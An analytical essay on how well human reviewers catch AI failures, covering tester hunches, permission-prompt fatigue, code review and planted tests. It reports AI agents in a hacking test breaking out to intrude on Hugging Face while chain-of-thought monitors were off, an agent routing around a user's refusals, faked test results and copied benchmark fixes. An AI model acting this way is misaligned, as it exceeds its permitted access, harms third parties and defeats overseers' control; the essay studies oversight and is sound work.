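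Each observation also had a fairly ordinary explanation. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so suspicious network activity might look like the test working as intended. A compromised service looks like a security fault, and engineers can patch the vulnerability without asking why the agents had tried to get out or whether they would try again. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face intrusion "primarily as a security issue", and only later as the result of models pursuing their tasks in ways nobody wanted.

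This account of what the responders were thinking is partly guesswork. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. So outsiders don't know why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, and the decision may have been reasonable given what they knew. OpenAI has been inconsistent about how bad the lapse was. It concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it writes only that they "could have", a line quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

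Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports an even earlier warning. Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The company responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues, according to an AI-generated summary of the same story in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

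The employees were right about the gap. OpenAI later found that its monitors of models' written reasoning had not been running on those hacking tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Unlike the GPT-4o testers, these employees had named a specific, fixable weakness, so vagueness can't be the only reason warnings fail. In both cases, heeding the warning meant accepting an obvious delay to avoid a risk that might never materialise.

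### The case for heeding hunches

An argument for taking hunches more seriously needs several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

First, experts' hunches have to be right more often than chance. This is well established for radiologists. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for people who test AI models, and Klein and Kahneman's conditions for skilled intuition give some reason to expect testers' hunches to be less accurate.

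The hunches must also add something to the automated checks. The mammogram studies provide evidence that they do, although the gain was small when it came from one radiologist. For AI, the only evidence is individual cases such as GPT-4o.

Then it has to be worth the cost of checking. If p is the chance that a hunch is right, and q is the chance that an investigation would find the problem in time, a company should investigate when

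p × q × (cost of the missed problem) > cost of the investigation

With p at 10% and q at 50%, investigating is worthwhile only if missing the problem would do more than 20 times as much harm as the investigation. Two extra days of testing before an update to a product with hundreds of millions of users could easily meet that threshold, and so could stopping one hacking test on June 27. Investigating a hunch that a model's jokes have become worse probably would not.

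The argument is weakest on its last premise, that companies currently give hunches too little weight. The public knows about the GPT-4o testers because the release went wrong. If users had loved the update, OpenAI would have had no reason to report that a few testers had felt uneasy. It had made five major updates to the model in the year up to that point, and it has not disclosed how often testers had doubts about the others. Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in the 1970s also showed that people overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. The warnings about Hugging Face stand out in a table of six rows, but the on-call staff saw theirs among an unknown number of other alerts.

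As a rough calculation, suppose that one release in 20 has a serious problem that automated checks missed, and that a tester's d′ is 1, like that of a radiologist who has half a second to view an image. With a threshold halfway between the peaks, the tester would flag 69% of the bad releases and 31% of the good ones. In 100 releases, that would be about three correct warnings and 29 false ones. If a company blocked every release the tester felt uneasy about, about nine in ten of those decisions would be wrong.

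So the objection rules out letting hunches block releases, but not requiring someone to investigate them. Under the formula above, one correct warning in ten can justify an investigation. If three testers flagged a release independently, the chance of a serious problem would rise from about 10% to 37%. However, testers are not independent if they have discussed the model with each other or share the same blind spots.

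The objection is weaker against the observations of May and June 2026, because the people who made them had seen agents break the rules of the test. The anomaly was real whether or not it led to an intrusion, and the only open question was how much it mattered.

### Records that would settle it

Companies could find out how good their testers' hunches are by recording all of them, including the wrong ones. The mammogram studies are a good model because every reader rated every image and the researchers already knew which women had cancer. In an AI company, every tester, including those who suspected nothing, would rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that something is wrong with a new model, and note any replies that bothered them. They would do this before seeing any test results or talking to colleagues. After a fixed period, perhaps three months, someone who had not seen the ratings would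 decide whether the model had a serious problem. The company could then calculate the testers' catch rate and false-alarm rate on models that had passed the automated checks.

If a hunch leads to an investigation and a repair, the problem never reaches users, and the record might wrongly show a false alarm. The recorded outcome should therefore include what the investigation found. Investigators should also look just as hard at some models that nobody worried about. Otherwise they will find more problems in the models that made testers uneasy simply because they searched those models harder.

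Public releases are too infrequent to measure testers' hit rate. Estimating a hit rate of around 70% to within 20 percentage points requires about 20 flawed models. At five updates a year, with one in 20 flawed, that would take 80 years. But companies also produce many candidate versions that they never release, some because of known faults. Testers could rate a mix of these faulty candidates and sound versions without knowing which were which, and a few months of ratings might be enough. The faults would need to be subtle and varied, since a tester who remembers the overly flattering model of April 2025 will spot a similar one at once.

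Decisions about alerts need a different record, which should explain above all why staff let something continue. It should be written at the time and stored where the next team will look. If the on-call staff had recorded on June 27 why they thought it was safe to leave agents with their own message board running, reviewers could now judge that reasoning without the benefit of hindsight, and the people who dealt with the outage eight days later might have read it.

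## Which human roles in AI pipelines detect anything

Until companies keep records like these, the case for human review depends mainly on the familiar argument that people and software make different mistakes, so a human in the loop (a person who can inspect or stop what an AI system does) will catch what the software misses.

The argument assumes five things: the person sees the case, the case contains visible signs of the problem, the person is paying attention, the person judges independently of the machine, and the person has the power to act. In the formula for extra catches, the first assumption is exposure, the last is part of follow-through, and the other three determine the conditional catch rate. Even if each assumption held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the person would stop only about a third of what the machine missed.

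### What reaches the person

In the largest pipelines, software chooses the few records that people read. Users of coding agents, by contrast, get so many permission prompts that many turn them off and see none. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and that 62% of users had either used this mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

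*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the user got a prompt, but it showed only the command, not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

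According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), permission prompts in commercial products typically show a single raw command, and a few products only ask whether to allow "this action". Previews of file changes and plans for a whole task are much more informative.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses forbidden workflows in which no single step looks wrong. For example, an agent may have permission to read a customer list and to post files on a public website. A reviewer whose prompt shows only the second step can't tell from it that the agent is about to publish the customer list.

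People who read the whole record have a better chance of catching errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The AI model that annotated the runs knew that all of them had failed, which makes such evidence easier to find. Still, the record often seems to contain signs of the error that a reader could notice.

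### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; its earlier count found 93%. These rates don't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them if 99% were harmless. Testing whether users read the prompts requires showing them a dangerous command.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that now makes these decisions by default blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

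People may be more careful with their own code than the testers, who had no project to lose. They may also be less careful when they have deadlines and nobody is evaluating them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. Anthropic had an interest in a good result for its classifier, and selecting easy commands would have raised the 89%. But easy commands should also have raised the human figure of 13.6%, which makes that result look worse.

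Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the classifier. However, users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

People are much less compliant when Claude shows them a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39% of plans. Most of these rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger, but a person who asks for a different approach has evidently read the plan.

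Experienced users let Claude work without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude work with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have stopped approving every step and now intervene when something goes wrong.

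That is plausible, but people mostly interrupt for reasons other than danger. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Still, these users are mainly paying attention to whether their work is going well, so they are better placed to notice a mistake that delays them than one that doesn't, such as a leaked password.

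### Different mistakes and different information

Anthropic's test also shows that people were less likely to catch the dangerous commands that the classifier missed than the ones it blocked. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six (5%) of those, even though every tester saw the dangerous command. They refused 137 (15%) of the 937 that the classifier blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

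Automation bias can't explain this overlap, because the testers were approving commands without the classifier's help. Some commands probably just look harmless, so both people and software miss them. Hiding the software's output from a reviewer therefore isn't enough to make their errors independent. It helps more if the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

Users of coding agents know what they meant, which automated review can get wrong. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had asked for, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the employee as having consented. Somebody who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The user can settle this in a second, so rare questions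 about intent are a better use of their attention than constant questions about commands.

People who direct a coding agent are less independent when they review its code, and they are not the best judges of whether an approach they suggested was a mistake. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues that found human involvement in AI-written changes often consists of steering the agent instead of independently reviewing its code.

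Finally, a refusal has to do more than block one action, or the reviewer has not caught the behaviour. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

### When asking more often catches less

If attention wears out, a system that asks for approval more often might catch less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this. An AI model scored 125 possible actions by a coding agent for risk. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead without review. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

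r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a floor of 20%.

| Capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
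|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The curve's detection rates are also generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh. Most of the 125 actions were deliberately difficult or ambiguous, so the percentages themselves mean little.

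The general idea still holds with more realistic numbers, however. The testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. If a filter showed a fresh user only half of the dangerous commands, among a handful of prompts, the user would refuse 8.5% of all dangerous commands. That is more than the 5% refused by someone who sees all of them but has already answered 50 prompts. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier to begin with.

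### Code review when AI writes the code

Code reviewers have more power than most people in a pipeline because a change normally needs their approval before it enters the codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer with AI. The company reached that goal about ten months later, when it was labelling about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

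| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and the total number of changes with a written comment probably rose by about two-thirds. But the comments covered a smaller share of the code, and most of the additional changes were approved without comment. Reviewers may approve a change silently because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong, although those with twice as many changes to approve are unlikely to read each one as carefully.

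Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-authored code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review and drew 9% more human comments. The pattern is much the same in open-source AI projects, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%, so volume seems to be the main threat to code review.

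He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, so the figure excludes faults that nobody has noticed. The researchers say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

### Eight roles compared

The table below rates eight common roles on the three factors. A data rater scores or labels a model's outputs, often to provide training data, and an on-call engineer responds to alerts and outages. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has published catch rates for most of these roles.

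| Role | Exposure to pipeline misses | Conditional catch rate | Follow-through | Added detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver of agent actions | High, unless the user has turned prompts off | Very low (5% in Anthropic's test) | Immediate, but the agent may try another route | Close to nominal for routine commands, better for plans and questions of intent |
| Reviewer of flagged items | Near zero, because software has chosen the cases | Makes little difference without exposure | Good | Nominal, though the role clears false alarms |
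| Code reviewer | Moderate and falling | Unknown, probably low for silent approvals | Strong, because the reviewer can block the change | Real where people have time to read |
| Data rater | Low, from a small sample | Low for anything outside the rubric | Weak if the form has no place for comments | Mostly nominal for new kinds of anomaly |
| Pre-release tester | High for common behaviour, near zero for rare behaviour | Moderate, but often only a vague impression | Weak if good metrics can overrule it | Real, but easily lost |
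| Auditor of unflagged records | Small, larger with well-chosen records | Moderate to high for a reader with time and an open question | Good if somebody then writes a check | The best prospect for new kinds of anomaly |
| On-call engineer | Limited to anomalies that break something or set off another alert | High for the fault, lower for what caused it | Fast for outages, weaker for strange behaviour | Real for disruptive anomalies |
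| Ordinary user | Tiny for each person, large for a popular product | Low unless the anomaly spoils the user's work | Slow, because reports are noisy | Real for faults that many people run into |

A reviewer of flagged items can still find something new by accident. A transcript that a monitor flagged for a suspicious download may also contain faked test results. The reviewer might notice them, although people who have found one problem are less likely to report a second.

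A small change in working conditions can also make a nominal role useful. The Planet Hunters volunteers had much the same job as data raters, but they had a discussion board where they could report anything odd.

### A proof that nobody has to read

In formal mathematics, people can leave nearly all of the checking to software. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading the proof at one second per line would take a person more than two years of full-time work.

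The next day the Lean community certified the proof as correct and gave its reasons in a blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same output. Several proof checkers, including independent ones written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two tools had confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that formal statement.

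Only the vetting of the statement depended on human judgement. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but it will also accept a valid proof about the wrong function. A person therefore has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the definitions behind it are right, especially the definition of the zeta function. In words, the formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

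This is close to an ideal job for human attention. The text is short, experts can take as long as they like, and any gap between the formal statement and the intended one must be in the text they are reading. They had also finished most of the work before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis before then, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof.

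Very little AI output comes with a statement this complete. Software tests capture only part of what a programmer wants, and nobody can formally define a good reply to a customer. But people can put more of their effort into reviewing the automated checks. For example, the tests in SWE-bench Verified did not check whether an agent had copied its bug fix. Someone who spots such a gap improves every later run, whereas approving a command affects only one action.

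### Who gets the blame

Some critics think that human oversight often protects institutions more than the public. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of such systems. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

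The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety operator but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The case only partly fits Elish's idea because the operator could have watched the road, although Uber had designed a job that people do badly.

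Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, apply the idea to AI agents, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that users can intervene in time only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it, and companies that provide only the button make users responsible for failures they can't prevent.

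Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Some of their evidence comes from people who use AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays, so that evidence is only suggestive about professional reviewers. Samir Passi co-wrote both works, so they shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

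Both works still call for people to oversee agents. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or policing. Providers must design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For some systems that identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

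Defenders of human review can argue that without such duties, a company has little reason to pay for the conditions that make oversight work. Review also has purposes besides detection. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm needs someone with the authority to reconsider, even if that reviewer would never have spotted the error alone. The software also fails, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

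The critics have the better evidence on detection. According to Mitchell and colleagues, governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people realistically can. The law can require overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but warnings prevented only some of the errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Green proposes a more demanding rule, under which an agency that wants to rely on human oversight would first have to show evidence that people can do it. If regulators asked for the same evidence, Article 14 would be much harder to satisfy with a nominal role.

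### Estimating what nobody has found

A company can gather such evidence without knowing how many anomalies exist. It can use capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, return them to the lake, and later make a second catch. If three-quarters of the second catch carry marks, the first catch must have contained about three-quarters of the fish in the lake.

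In a pipeline, software makes one catch and human auditors make the other. Suppose the software finds 90 anomalies, the auditors find 20, and 15 anomalies appear on both lists. The software has then caught 75% of what the auditors found. If it catches the same share of all anomalies, the total is

N = (software's catches × auditors' catches) / overlap = 90 × 20 / 15 = 120

The software and the auditors have together found 95 of an estimated 120 anomalies, so about 25 remain unfound. The auditors found five of the estimated 30 that the software missed, so their exposure multiplied by their conditional catch rate is about 17%.

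The auditors don't have to read every record, but they must choose records without regard to the software's flags. If they read only flagged cases, everything they find will already be on the software's list. The formula will then give a total of 90, as if the software had missed no cases, even when it has missed some.

The estimate is also very uncertain because the sample is small. With 15 matches out of 20, the software's true catch rate could plausibly be between 53% and 89%, which puts the total between about 100 and 170.

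The more serious problem is that software and auditors may have the same blind spots. If there were another 40 anomalies that neither could recognise, all three counts would stay the same. The estimate would still be 120, while the true total would be 160.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows how large this error can be, because we know how many there were. The classifier caught 937, the testers caught 143, and 137 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of 978, fairly close to the real 1,053, but that total would mean only 35 dangerous commands got past both, when 110 did.

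The estimate can also be too high if auditors deliberately look where the software is weak. Few of their finds will then match the software's list, and a smaller overlap produces a higher estimate. With randomly chosen records, this error is less likely than shared blind spots, so the company should usually treat the result as a minimum.

The method works only if anomalies are common enough for auditors to find. At 100 anomalies per million records and a catch rate of 0.7, auditors would have to read about 290,000 records to find 20. For anomalies that rare, planting known errors in the records they review is a more practical way to measure their catch rate, though only for the kinds of error someone has thought to plant.

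## Staffing and workflow that keep people noticing

Planting errors may keep reviewers alert as well as measure what they catch. The table lists this and seven other changes a company can make to staffing and workflow, and shows which factor in the formula for extra catches each one mainly raises.

| Change | Factor it mainly raises | Main cost | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tests | Conditional catch rate, for errors like the planted ones | Writing realistic plants and replacing them | Large field studies, with mixed results |
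| Reading unflagged samples | Exposure | Many hours spent on normal records | Arithmetic and a simulation |
| Self-chosen breaks and rotation | Conditional catch rate | Handovers and lost familiarity | Field studies of breaks, expert proposals for rotation |
| Reviewers who gain nothing by approving | Follow-through | A separate team and slower approvals | A field experiment in another industry |
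| Staff who use the system for real work | Exposure | Faults disrupt the staff's own work | Individual cases |
| Unassigned time to pursue oddities | Follow-through | Paid hours that often lead nowhere | Individual cases |
| Easy reporting with a guaranteed reply | Follow-through | People to sort and answer reports | A large field study of email |
| A rule for when a hunch delays a release | Follow-through | Some needless delays | Arithmetic and individual cases |

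### Planted threats in passengers' bags

Airports have the most developed system of planted tests. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it had planted one. If so, the screener examines the image again without the planted threat; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 remark by Donald Broadbent that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and factory inspectors.

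In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million plants that 728 screeners saw at one airport over four years. The system put a plant in 2.9% of bags. They compared the screeners' scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the plants had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. The scores therefore separate stronger screeners from weaker ones, but they overstate how often screeners catch real items, because the plants were easier to spot.

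A reliable score also takes a lot of plants. At this airport, about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison as long as the plants were still reasonably hard. Decisions that affect someone's job need a more precise score, which took more than 200 plants on average. If 2.9% of transcripts are plants, a researcher who reads 20 transcripts a week would need over three years to see 100 plants. A company with few readers should therefore pool their results and use them to evaluate the review process rather than individual readers. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends aggregating the data and using a large library of plants that resemble the real threats.

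Screeners could learn to recognise planted items instead of threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested this with 83 screeners and 600 images from an airport's system (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). In almost one image in six, the planted item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, and screeners caught more of these. But the researchers estimate that without this clue the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so most planted items still tested whether screeners could recognise threats.

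Incidents planted in transcripts may be easier to recognise as fake. If someone pastes a password theft into an ordinary session, the agent never mentions it again and nothing later in the transcript depends on it. A more realistic method is to have an agent misbehave in a sealed environment and plant the entire session.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only ever see planted threats may take the message "no plant present" to mean that the bag is safe, when it could mean that the threat is real. Frequent covert tests reduce this risk by making real threats seem more likely. An AI company could also wait until someone has investigated a reviewer's report before revealing whether the anomaly was a plant.

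Planted anomalies do little to help people catch the kinds that nobody has described, as the experiment with Ts and Os suggested, but they can show people where the software is weak. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If transcripts are similar, human readers should spend some time looking for what ought to be in the record but isn't, such as a test that the agent never ran.

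### What to do when someone misses a plant

Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Employees who fall for one usually see a training page. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month study of this practice with 14,773 employees of a large company. Employees assigned to see the training page took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, while those not assigned to see it took 2,155. Of the survey respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe.

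In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues got a slightly better result from a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. Training lowered the failure rate by only 2%, and over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. The choice of email mattered much more, since some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. A team's score on planted tests can therefore improve just because that month's tests were easier.

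*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) concludes that such training works by periodically reminding employees of the threat, because they rarely read the material. That suggests sending reviewers a short message after they miss a planted anomaly, instead of making them take a course. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a miss could also trigger a break or a change of task. They caution that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to raise their scores.

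A test with planted errors should also record what reviewers did about each error, because recognising one doesn't always change their decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%).

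### Reading what the software passed

Reading unflagged records is the most direct way to raise exposure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food assistance, where reviewers look for incorrect payments. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the error target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when they also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the AI flagged every detectable error, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary review added more when the AI flagged fewer errors. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, so it can't show how well people would do.

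### Breaks, rotation and pace

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports the four-month study mentioned earlier, in which 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to the 20-minute limit. Detection among the 22 declined only when bags came quickly. The paper also describes an earlier study at another airport, where screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of planted items at first and 87% after half an hour.

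The longer sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so most screeners stopped well before the hour. Stopping early may have hidden some fatigue, but it also suggests that people can judge when to stop. The paper cites a laboratory study of novices in which self-chosen breaks worked as well as fixed ones. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested professional screeners for an hour and found that regular breaks did not affect performance, although screeners who worked straight through reported more distress. Self-chosen breaks therefore look safe and almost free for people who read transcripts, provided that nobody sets them a fast pace.

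Where screeners work may also affect how much they detect. CASRA's September 2024 publication on remote versus local cabin baggage screening reports that screeners detected more prohibited items from a remote room than beside the X-ray machine, but took longer on each bag.

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes proposals by the consultant Leigh Coney to pass AI reviews between teams, appoint a different "AI skeptic" each week and occasionally bring in outside experts. A newcomer isn't yet used to the system's output and may question something that regular reviewers accept. But noticing something you weren't looking for depends on knowing what is normal, and someone who moves to a new product every month may never learn it. It is probably better to keep one experienced reader in place and rotate the second.

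### Reviewers who gain nothing by approving

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an AI system's output should be responsible for overseeing it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned some factories to a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, the auditors did not choose their factories, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

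The experiment changed several things together, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to separating the roles. The old auditors could read their instruments, and they saw the problem but didn't report it. The reform therefore improved reporting more than the ability to detect pollution.

In an AI company, an engineer who needs a change approved by Friday has a similar reason to accept an innocent explanation. But the engineer knows what the agent was supposed to do, and an independent reviewer may not. A sensible division is for the engineer to explain what was intended and for someone outside the project to decide whether an oddity needs investigation. The company would have to pay an outside reviewer and wait while that person learns the context.

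### Real use and spare time

A company can cheaply expose its staff to more of a system's behaviour by having them use the version the public uses for work they care about. Users are well placed to catch the omissions that Litvak's AI systems missed. An engineer who needs a backup will discover that the agent never made one, whereas a reviewer reading about a successful upgrade may not think to check for one. The drawbacks are that staff run into the faults too, and that they see only the kinds of behaviour their own work brings out.

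Unassigned time helps people follow up what they have noticed, which Freund nearly didn't do with the XZ backdoor. Some companies give staff a fixed allowance, such as the 15% of working time that 3M is known for. We can't tell from the well-known products of such schemes how many hours produced nothing useful.

A fixed time allowance is also a time-consuming way to catch anomalies. Four hours a week for 20 engineers adds up to two full-time jobs, whether or not anything odd has happened. A company could instead let anyone spend up to a day on an unexplained result without asking permission. If that happened five times a month, it would take at most 40 hours instead of roughly 350. People with urgent deadlines may never use this option, so managers would have to move the deadline when somebody did.

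### Reports that get an answer

The company that Lain and colleagues studied also gave more than 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees reported at a steady rate for 15 months. On average, about 10% of the reports of a test email arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers identified 252 large campaigns of real phishing emails from the last five months of reports.

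The button also created little work for the security team. Employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the experiment. Software sorted most of them, leaving 689 for people to judge, or about 1.5 a day. This sorting let the company encourage staff to report whenever they had doubts, even though only 68% of reports were accurate.

Employees who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because only employees who had reported at least one real or simulated phishing email could get this feedback, and people who report often are more likely to have done so. The effect is still believable, and the same paper cites earlier research in which employees were reluctant to report because they got slow answers or couldn't see what happened to their reports.

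An AI company could put a similar button in every internal tool, attach the session automatically and promise an answer within, say, two working days. The reply should explain what caused the odd behaviour, so that the reporter learns more about what is normal. Behaviour is harder to sort than email because no standard filter can recognise "slightly off", so people at a company of that size would probably have to review more than 1.5 reports a day.

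### When a hunch can delay a release

The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had no agreed way to get their concerns investigated. Toyota's factories offer a model. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. Workers can pull the cord on weak evidence because a false alarm usually causes very little disruption.

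For an AI release, the equivalent is a short, automatic hold. Three testers could record their impressions separately. If at least two felt something was wrong, the release would wait two days while a named person investigated. After that, an executive could approve the release, but would have to record why.

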